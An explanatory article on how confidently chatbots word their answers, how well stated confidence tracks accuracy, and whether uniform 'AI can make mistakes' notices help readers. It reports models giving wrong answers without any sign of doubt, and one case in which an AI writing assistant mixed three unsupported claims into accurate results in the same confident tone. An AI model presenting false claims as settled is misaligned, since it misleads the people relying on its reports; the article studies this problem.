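# Confident tone and the placement of uncertainty warnings in chatbot answers

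## What counts as a confident tone and what counts as a warning

Chatbots are programs that answer questions in conversational language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. They can write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false. A false answer can be as grammatical and sound as confident as a true one, so readers who don't already know the facts have little basis for telling the two apart. Companies commonly add a short notice that AI makes mistakes. Researchers in linguistics, machine learning and psychology study how confident chatbot answers sound, how often that confidence is justified, and whether the notices help.

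Take a small error. Asked when Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, gave the year as 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The same mistake could reach a reader in at least four forms:

- Flat: Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987.
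- Hedged: Bob Marley's home probably became a museum in 1987, but I am not sure of the year.
- With a number: Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 (confidence: 70%).
- Flat, with a footer: Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. Below it, in small type: AI can make mistakes.

The flat version has a confident tone because its wording presents the claim as settled, even without the word "certainly". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, notes that a speaker who says "Mo will pass the exam" already expresses some confidence. The speaker can raise that confidence with a strengthener ("I am sure that") or lower it with a hedge ("might", "probably").

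Leaving something out can also make an answer sound more settled than it should. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes several models that presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer is overconfident because it lacks a caveat, even if none of its wording is boastful.

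Tone is a matter of degree, and researchers score it on a scale. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a language model rates statements from 0 (hesitant, non-committal) to 1 (no room for doubt), and the researchers compare its ratings with human judgments.

The percentage in the third version is a stated confidence, and one wrong answer doesn't discredit it. A chatbot that states 70% confidence in each of a hundred answers should get about thirty of them wrong. Only a large batch of answers can show whether the chatbot is calibrated, meaning that its percentages match how often it is right.

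How much the wording matters depends partly on what counts as the fault. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose reserving "hallucination", the usual name for a chatbot's invented facts, for confident errors, meaning wrong information given without appropriate qualification. By that definition, the flat answer about the museum is a hallucination, while the hedged one is a wrong guess. The fourth version is presumably still a hallucination, because its footer qualifies every answer equally.

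### Three senses of confidence

"Confidence" can mean the model's internal probability, the confidence its words express, or the confidence the reader ends up with. These can differ widely for the same answer.

The internal probability comes from the probabilities a language model assigns to every word or word fragment that could come next. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) calculate it for multiple-choice questions by rescaling the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D to add up to 1. If a model gives B a probability of 0.42 and the other three letters a combined 0.18, its confidence in B is 0.42 / 0.60, or 0.70. They also use a cruder method, in which they ask the same question ten times and count the matching answers. Seven matching answers give a confidence of 0.7.

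A free-text answer has no option letters to compare, so Terranova and colleagues average the probabilities of its words. They regard the result as a sign of fluency more than of confidence. This makes sense because a model can spread its probability over several phrasings of the same date, so a low average for one sentence doesn't necessarily mean the model is uncertain about the fact.

None of these figures is the probability that the answer is true. A model might return 1987 ten times out of ten and still be wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", in which the wording matches the model's internal state but that state is wrong. They want "I am confident" to mean that the chatbot would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" to mean that it might well give a conflicting one. This is a weaker requirement than knowing the truth, and arguably a more achievable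 one.

Expressed confidence is the confidence that an answer's wording or stated number conveys. It is the only one of the three that appears on the screen, a point central to the argument of Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 judge political statements that fact-checkers had already rated. Their automatic scores for assertive wording agreed well with human impressions, but both were at most weakly related to the model's internal certainty. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model's reported confidence as a lossy channel, meaning that some of the ranking from less sure to more sure can survive the translation into words, but the figures themselves may still be miscalibrated.

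More information is lost when somebody reads the words. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues collect, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take "possible" to mean something more likely when it concerns deafness than when it concerns insomnia, even where the two conditions are equally common. And people hedge to be polite, especially to a boss or a teacher, so a listener can't always take "you might have misunderstood" as a sign of doubt.

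Terranova and colleagues therefore showed ten readers in each of seven languages answers worded with varying degrees of certainty, and asked for the lowest and highest confidence that the AI seemed to have in each answer. The average English range ran from about 39% to 61%. Japanese readers gave strongly worded answers lower values than readers of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi readers gave the weakest wordings higher values than most. A hedge that works as intended in one language may be too strong or too weak in another.

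Even these ranges record only how sure the model seemed to the annotators. A reader can think an answer sounds 90% sure and still not believe it.

Percentages avoid some of the vagueness of words. But people tend to treat multiples of five as round numbers, and Terranova and colleagues found that models tend to use them, so a stated 75% may only mean a loose "fairly sure".

### What a notice can convey if it never changes

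A general warning, such as the footer in the fourth version, has the same wording on every answer. A specific warning identifies a particular answer or claim as doubtful. The hedge about the year is a specific warning, and a coloured mark over "1987" would be another.

In February 2026, the startup Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches on behalf of the New York Times and judged 91% of the AI Overviews accurate. Google disputes the analysis, saying the benchmark contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The line "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses" appeared below every answer, right or wrong.

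Round the figures and suppose that 10 answers in 100 are wrong and all 100 carry the notice. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is wrong, given that it carries the notice, is

P(wrong | notice) = P(notice | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(notice) = 1 × 0.10 / 1 = 0.10.

The notice appears equally often on right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. The chance that an answer is wrong stays at 10% after the reader sees the notice.

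Suppose instead that a specific warning marks 8 of the 10 wrong answers and, mistakenly, 9 of the 90 right ones. Of the 17 marked answers, 8 (47%) are wrong, compared with 2 of the 83 unmarked answers (about 2%). A reader with time to check 17 answers would come across 8 errors by following the marks, but an average of only 1.7 by picking at random under the general notice. However, the two unmarked errors may look safer than they would without the marks.

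The difference between tone and a warning is whether the signal varies with the answer, not where it appears on the screen. If a chatbot opened every reply with "I may be wrong, but", the phrase would work like a footer even though it sits inside the answer. The same is true of numbers. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its resolution, meaning how much higher its confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones, is zero.

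A middle kind of warning covers one type of content. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) contrasts general reminders with information about where a system tends to fail. A warning such as "This chatbot often gets dates wrong" would lead a reader to question the museum answer and not many others, though it would also cast doubt on correct dates.

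A general warning can still correct a reader's overall expectation. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about 20% thought it rarely or never does. People in that last group might learn something new from the footer.

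Raising a reader's estimate of how often a chatbot is wrong might also change whether they should check its answers. Suppose a check takes one minute and always catches an error, and an uncaught error wastes twenty minutes. Someone who believes that 2% of answers are wrong expects to lose 0.4 minutes per unchecked answer, so it makes sense for them not to check. At 10%, the expected loss is 2 minutes, and checking saves time on average. But the same reasoning then applies to every answer with the same stakes, including the 90% that are right. The warning "can make mistakes" also gives no reason to estimate 10%, because it is equally true of a system that errs once in a thousand answers and one that errs in every second answer.

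### Notices about something other than accuracy

Warnings about accuracy often appear near notices that tell users they are dealing with a machine. One of the sample notices that Kelley and colleagues tested combined "This app uses AI" with "Double-check for accuracy!" Only the second part bears on whether to believe the answer, because the first would be just as true of an app that never made an error. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to inform users that they are interacting with AI, which is also a disclosure rather than a warning about accuracy.

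The other kind advises the reader to see a professional, or says that the text is no substitute for one. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small exploratory survey, used both kinds, with "This is general information, not medical advice" for health texts and "may be inaccurate or incomplete" for texts about AI. The medical sentence concerns the role of the text and perhaps who is responsible for it, so it could appear under a fully accurate account of how vaccines work.

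Someone who thinks AI is unreliable will take "This app uses AI" as a reason for caution, but that caution comes from what the person already believed. A reader who thinks computers don't make errors could take the same words as reassurance.

### From noticing to relying

A warning about accuracy prevents a mistake only if the reader notices it, doubts the answer, checks the answer against another source, and acts on the result. Blanchard and colleagues separate doubt, checking and reliance in much the same way, and they distinguish trying to check from succeeding. Losses at each step compound, so if half of the readers got through each of noticing, doubting, checking and finding the error, about 6 in 100 would end up with the right date.

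A reader can notice the footer and agree with it, yet not doubt that the museum opened in 1987. The year is plausible, and believing that chatbots sometimes err gives the reader no particular reason to suspect this answer.

Doubt doesn't always lead to a check, either. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer about their habits, 75% said that they check at least sometimes, though this is self-reported and probably too high. One person who doesn't check said that the point of using AI was to be quick and that checking is "an extra step". Asked why they check, 11% of the 890 said that they do it when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which would catch an absurd answer but not a date that is wrong by one year.

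Checking an answer's sources can also fail to expose an error. Google's answer about the museum linked to three sources: a Facebook page by Marley's daughter Cedella with photographs but no opening date, an inexact travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. A reader who clicked through and stopped at Wikipedia's "1987" would have become more confident in the wrong date.

It is just as risky to infer that people who rely less on a false answer have read the warning or looked anything up. A person may drop an answer without checking it, or doubt it and use it anyway because nothing better is at hand. Doubt can also come from something other than the warning. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death. The answer confused him because he had already seen a news story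 that mentioned Hogan's death, and a newspaper headline directly beneath the answer also contradicted it.

Less reliance is not always better. Over-reliance means following a wrong answer, and the surest way to avoid it is to ignore the chatbot altogether. If 10 of 100 answers were wrong, a reader who did this would avoid 10 errors but lose 90 correct answers. Appropriate reliance means following the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. If an experiment includes only false answers, researchers can't distinguish readers who do this from those who ignore every answer.

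## How closely an answer's confidence follows its accuracy

A chatbot's expressions of doubt help a reader only if they accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. It can express doubt by hedging, stating a percentage or declining to answer. Researchers mostly test these methods separately, and the results can conflict even for a single model.

### Calibration error, the Brier score and resolution

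Imagine four chatbots that answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right each. They differ only in the confidence they state.

| Chatbot | Stated confidence | Average confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70% on every answer | 0 points | 0 points | 0.21 | 0 points |
| Sorting | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on 40 answers (16 right) | 0 points | 0 points | 0.15 | 29 points |
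| Boastful | 98% on every answer | +28 points | 28 points | 0.29 | 0 points |
| Backward | 90% on 50 answers (25 right), 50% on 50 answers (45 right) | 0 points | 40 points | 0.33 | −19 points |

The simplest measure is average confidence minus accuracy. Boastful's average confidence is 98% and its accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident by 28 percentage points. But overconfidence on some answers cancels out underconfidence on others, so Backward gets a perfect zero even though its confidence is highest where its accuracy is lowest.

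Calibration error removes the cancelling. Researchers group the answers into bands of similar stated confidence, measure how far each band's average confidence lies from its accuracy, and average the distances:

calibration error = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |average confidence in band − accuracy in band|

For Backward, this is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.50| + 0.5 × |0.50 − 0.90| = 0.40, or 40 points. The result depends somewhat on where the researchers draw the bands.

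The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, needs no bands. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (stated confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a chatbot's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer stated at 90% confidence has a penalty of 0.81, and one stated at 60% has a penalty of 0.36. Overstating confidence raises the average penalty. If a chatbot has a 70% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.21 when it states 70%, 0.25 when it states 90% and 0.30 when it states 100%.

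Being right more often also lowers the Brier score, so a good score can reflect knowledge more than self-assessment. A useful comparison is the score a model would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. For a model that is right on a share *a* of the questions, that score is *a* × (1 − *a*), or 0.21 at 70%. A model that scores lower than this must, on average, state higher confidence on its right answers than on its wrong ones.

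Resolution directly measures how closely confidence follows accuracy. Sorting's confidence averages 79% on its right answers and 50% on its wrong ones, a difference of 29 points. A reader with time to check 40 answers would find 24 of Sorting's 30 errors by checking the answers with 40% confidence, but only about 12 of Uniform's errors by picking answers at random.

### What "probably" means from one subject to the next

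Testing whether a hedge such as "probably" matches a model's accuracy requires giving the hedge a numerical value. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) used how often a model was right when it used each hedge. If a model's answers with "fairly certain" are right 80% of the time, "fairly certain" means 80% for that model. The paper did not rely on how sure a hedge sounds to people, because a model could use the hedge consistently but with a different meaning.

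Liu and colleagues measured how often answers containing a given hedge were correct, using seven models, including GPT-4o, and seven collections of questions that ranged from school mathematics to medicine and law. A hedge's accuracy on one set of questions predicted its accuracy on new questions from the same collection fairly well, with an average error of 8.2 points. The error rose to 17.7 points when the new questions came from a different collection. When the same models were asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the average error was 16.6 points.

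In collections of questions where a model did worse overall, its answers with a given hedge were also right less often, which suggests that the model kept using similar words as the questions got harder. Answers marked "fairly certain" might then be right 85% of the time on everyday facts and 65% of the time on case law, and a reader with a single question can't tell which figure applies. The order of the hedges, ranked by accuracy, also changed between collections. The average rank correlation was 0.21, where 1 would mean that every hedge kept its place. More accurate models did better in both respects, but the best rank correlation was only 0.37.

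Accuracy is a demanding standard, because a model can have consistently high internal confidence in a false claim. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested the weaker standard of whether a model's hedges match its internal confidence. Like Terranova and colleagues, they estimated this confidence by repeating each question, but they scored each sentence separately, by the share of new answers that didn't contradict it. They then averaged the scores of all sentences containing a given marker, such as "I think", to find the internal confidence associated with it. They treated the absence of a hedge as another marker.

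Across 13 models and 11 datasets, different hedges had similar average levels of internal confidence behind them. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages divided by their mean ranged from 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.29 for a small Llama model. If a model's hedges averaged an internal confidence of 0.80, a ratio of 0.08 would put most of them between about 0.74 and 0.86. Averages always vary less than the values behind them, so some of this similarity is unavoidable. But the internal confidence of single sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1, and the choice of hedge conveyed little of that variation.

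Liu and Cohan at first got a better result on ranking than the 2025 study, with correlations of 0.68 or more for most models. Much of this came from the unhedged sentences. When they left those out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen model, although it barely changed for one small Qwen model. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but much less from whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

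Larger models tended to use each hedge more consistently across tasks. Part of that consistency is easy to achieve, because a model whose hedges all go with nearly the same internal confidence can't be far off on a new task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error across tasks (0.12), but its spread was only 0.08 and its rank correlation, 0.32, was the lowest of the thirteen models. Telling models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty didn't help. When Liu and Cohan gave four models this instruction, the spread narrowed in all four.

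Both studies prompted the models to express doubt in words. In an ordinary conversation, models may not hedge at all. In the multilingual study by Terranova and colleagues, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong.

An early test of commercial products found a much weaker match between confidence and accuracy. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search would trace within the first three results. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Even if all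 15 of those responses were wrong, the other 119 errors (89%) carried no sign of doubt.

The Tow Center ran each query once, on a task that chatbots were particularly bad at, and its figures are for products from early 2025. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) cites the closest thing to a follow-up, in which the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Some of the answers were wildly inaccurate, but a test on one breaking story can't show whether the ratio of hedges to errors has changed.

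### Percentages on request

A stated percentage is easier to score than a hedge, and researchers can get one from any chatbot by asking. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores these percentages on 200 multiple-choice questions, all unpublished so that models can't have trained on them. A quarter of the questions involve picturing physical events, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another quarter are calculations in which a rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong answer. The third group asks for particular words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The last group is practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

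Each of 15 models answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. The models were told that 25 means a random guess among the four options. One human volunteer took the same test once, with internet access and a minute per question. The last column below shows the measure from the worked example.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score from stating own accuracy every time |
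|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top three have nearly the same Brier score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's depends more on accuracy and the volunteer's more on knowing which answers were likely to be wrong. The volunteer answered fewer questions correctly than either model but had the lowest calibration error, at 5.3 points. Though one person's results are weak evidence about people in general, the comparison shows that the two leading models had no clear advantage over the volunteer in judging their own answers.

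Three of the 15 models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) would have scored as well or better if they had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question. Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, nearly always stated a confidence close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its answers were hardly more likely to be right when its confidence was higher. On the unknowable questions, the better models made the harmless error of underconfidence, stating 25% although they guessed right more often than that.

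These results apply most directly to short questions with four options and an explicit request for a number. They are of little use for judging a three-paragraph answer in which one date is wrong. They are also harder to interpret because several OpenAI and Google models declined to reproduce words from copyrighted books. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored those refusals as random guesses at 25%, although a refusal over copyright isn't a sign of doubt.

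*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on a more realistic task. The models acted as financial analysts, with tools for searching a folder of invented credit memos, committee minutes and company reports. They answered 41 questions three times each, and most questions required linking facts from several documents. The folder held only the documents that contained the answer in the easier condition, and all the documents in the harder one.

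In the harder condition, 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence, which was 80 or above in 120 of them (72%) and below 50 in only 15. These figures cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often confident answers were wrong. A perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% on every answer would be wrong a tenth of the time, and all of its wrong answers would be above 80. Judging calibration requires looking at all the high-confidence answers, including the correct ones.

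Sánchez compares stated confidence with accuracy for two models. In the harder condition, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 on 118 of its 123 answers. Its confidence on those 118 averaged 98.4, but 81% were right, so it was overconfident by 17 points. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90 on 81 answers, with an average of 93.5, and 89% of them were right. It was less accurate when it stated lower confidence, with 65% right among the 26 answers in the 80s and one right among the six below 60.

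Models sometimes used up their search budget and had to answer with what they had found. GPT-5.6 Sol did this 25 times and got 11 of those answers right. Only five of all its answers had a stated confidence below 90, so at least 20 of these 25 were at 90 or above. Running out of searches is a clear reason for doubt, but it hardly affected the model's stated confidence.

The grading makes all of these gaps uncertain. Sánchez's automatic grader marked correct answers wrong if their form was unexpected, such as a date in another format or "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Under a provisional regrading, the number of wrong answers fell, and the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80 or above dropped from 72% to about 50%. Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent overconfidence may therefore come from the grading. The models also could not abstain, because the form required an answer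 and a confidence number. The audit is stronger evidence that confident errors persist when relevant facts are scattered among irrelevant ones than it is of how common those errors are.

Sánchez also ran into the problem while writing the paper with Claude Fable 5 as an assistant. The model presented accurate tables of results together with three unsupported claims about the study, including that the study had no questions requiring long chains of evidence. The tone was the same for both, and Sánchez noticed the unsupported claims only because the description of the study's design didn't make sense. This is a single incident, but it illustrates how the true parts of an answer can make the false parts more believable.

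### The same model on different tasks

*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for the same two models. The researchers showed 198 portraits to 19 models, one at a time, and asked whether each was a real photograph or AI-generated. Each model also gave a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. Most of the 14 models tested in June 2026 were overconfident. The most overconfident was Llama 4 Maverick, whose average confidence was 29 points above its accuracy. Four weeks later the researchers tested five new models. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 0.1 points above its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below.

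An average difference of 0.1 points can hide errors in both directions, as Backward's did, so resolution matters here too. Resolution also improved. In June, most models' average confidence differed by less than 2 points between right and wrong answers, and the best model was 7.8 points more confident when right. In July, that gap reached 8.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.3 for Claude Fable 5, and 12.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. These gaps are still modest. A model that averages 94% confidence on its right answers and 86% on its wrong ones gives the reader a real but easily missed clue.

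Kim and colleagues sorted 3,738 reasons written by the models by content and found essentially no expressions of intuition or uncertainty, whereas 49% of the people in their earlier study said they had relied partly on feeling. One wrong answer described an AI-generated face as natural and authentic, with a confidence of 95. The models gave their confidence as a separate number, so it isn't surprising that they left doubt out of a one-sentence reason. But a product that showed the reason without the number would hide the only signal of confidence that varied.

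The portrait task is narrow. It has two possible answers, real photographs carry half the scoring weight, and the fakes come from two image generators of July 2025. The results also depended on the four labelled example portraits that the models saw first. With one alternative set of examples, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 84.5%. If its confidence had stayed the same, the model would have been overconfident by about 8 percentage points instead of 0.1.

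In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its author, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. Lee chose the texts because they defy stereotypes, and the teenager's is the most formal and hesitant. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, with an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but Lee found that only one of the six models tended to be more confident when it was right. Three texts are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, but the results show that a misleading cue can raise confidence while lowering accuracy.

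| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: accuracy / average confidence | Claude Fable 5: accuracy / average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading values off charts (Sánchez) | 97% / 98% | 97% / 89% |
| Searching the full finance folder, answers stated at 90 or above (Sánchez) | 81% / 98% | 89% / 94% |
| Telling real portraits from AI-generated ones (Kim and colleagues) | 93% / 93% | 89% / 83% |
| Matching exam answers to authors (Lee) | 63% / 64% | 94% / 67% |

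In the table, both models' calibration varies by task. GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% confidence was about right for charts and far too high for the finance folder. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident on three tasks and slightly overconfident on the fourth. A calibration figure from one benchmark therefore can't safely be applied to another kind of question, which is roughly what Liu and colleagues found for hedges. Someone who learned from the chart quiz to trust GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% would trust the same figure too much on an answer about a credit memo.

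Newer models have nonetheless improved. In ConfidenceBench, the Brier score of the Claude Opus models fell from 0.191 (version 4.1) to 0.149 (4.5) and 0.103 (4.6), and that of the Claude Sonnet models fell from 0.251 to 0.183 and 0.145 over three versions. Greater accuracy explains only part of this improvement, since Opus 4.1 beat its own baseline by about 0.03 and Opus 4.6 by about 0.08. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did better with its standard or high reasoning setting than with the low one.

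The improvement on portraits is harder to interpret. If a model keeps stating about 90% confidence while its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, its overconfidence disappears without any change in how it expresses doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score of 0.073 partly reflects this, because giving its accuracy rate as its confidence on every portrait would have scored between 0.07 and 0.08, depending on how the types of image are weighted. The rise in resolution is better evidence that the confidence figures became more informative. None of these four studies tested the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

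### Declining to answer

Abstention is the bluntest way to show doubt, and there are more recent results for it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. The company, which compares AI models, reports three figures for each:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
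- The net score counts a right answer as plus one, a wrong answer as minus one and a refusal as zero. It runs from −100 to 100.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't get right, which include wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so 12% of its answers were wrong, and the remaining 9% were refusals or partial answers. It therefore gave a wrong answer to 12 of every 21 questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 57%. Rounding in the published figures could move this rate between 51% and 63%, but even at the low end the model answered wrongly more often than it refused or answered partially.

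Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%. When it lacks the right answer, it almost always declines to answer or gives a partial answer. Its net score is not among the top three, the lowest of which is 64, so at that hallucination rate its accuracy can be at most about 66%. Out of 100 questions, Argon therefore answers at least 12 fewer correctly than Claude Fable 5.2, but it gives at most about 4 wrong answers, compared with Fable's 12.

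Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one error cancels one right answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering adds *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering raises the expected score whenever *p* is above 50%, even at 55%, where almost half of the answers would be wrong. If an error did nine times as much harm as a right answer did good, answering would be worthwhile only above 90%, and Argon's caution would look much more attractive.

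A model that knows few facts, and so has low accuracy, can still abstain readily, because abstaining requires only some internal sign that a fact is missing and a tendency to act on that sign. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests a very small model with 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, but its accuracy and net score would also be 0.

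The Tow Center found a similar divergence in 2025. The paid versions of two search tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, answered more queries correctly than the free versions but also got more wrong. According to CJR, this was mainly because they gave definite answers where the free versions would decline. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, declined more queries than it answered.

The hallucination rate can be misleading when read alone, because its denominator is the number of questions a model did not answer correctly, which may be small for an accurate model. A model with 98 right answers and 2 wrong ones would have a hallucination rate of 100%. A model with 20 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 72 refusals would have a rate of 10%, despite giving four times as many wrong answers. The share of given answers that are wrong is more relevant to someone reading an answer. Leaving partial answers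 aside, that is 12 out of 91 for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 13%.

AA-Omniscience records whether a model answered and whether it was right, but not how it worded the answer, so hedging in those 13% would presumably not change the score. If a museum did not open in 1987, "The museum opened in 1987" and "I think it was 1987, but please check" are both incorrect answers, although only the first is a hallucination as Yona and colleagues define it. A high hallucination rate on this benchmark therefore shows that a model seldom abstains when it should, but not whether it sounded sure.

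A model may also express doubt without refusing to answer. In ConfidenceBench, the Claude models almost never declined a question and instead stated lower confidence percentages, while GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time. A test that counted only refusals would have missed the doubt in Claude's answers.

Artificial Analysis also runs a style benchmark, AA-PersonalityBench, which has judges rate 30 personality traits and measures 21 features of how a model communicates. It does not measure whether the model is correct, so even a precise count of hedges would not show whether they fall on the wrong answers. A model that hedged a random tenth of its answers would get the same count as one that hedged exactly the tenth that were wrong.

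## Why models sound surer than they should be

Most of a chatbot's overconfidence appears to come from post-training, the second of the two stages in building it. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Developers then turn this "base model" into an assistant, using sample conversations, human ratings and automatically graded tasks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an OpenAI chart of GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers. The probabilities matched the model's accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, and less closely afterwards.

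*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in six newer models that anyone can download. Post-training raised their accuracy on a set of exam questions by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but also raised their calibration error by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a chat, with separate turns for user and assistant, added another 2.7 points to the calibration error.

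Pretraining explains many false answers. A model can learn spelling from patterns in text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result doesn't explain why a finished chatbot gives a wrong date instead of saying "I don't know". When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

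### Guessing pays on most tests

Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, and guessing is still better at 1%. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

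A penalty for errors changes the sums. If each error costs *k* points, a model with probability *p* of being right earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *k*,

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *t* = *k*/(1 + *k*) and solve for the penalty: *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For the model that is 30% sure, this gives:

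| Threshold *t* | Penalty per error | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Guess |
| 25% | 1/3 | 0.07 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | Abstain |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to the 50% row. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to state such a threshold in their instructions, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing can still raise a model's score when the search finds nothing.

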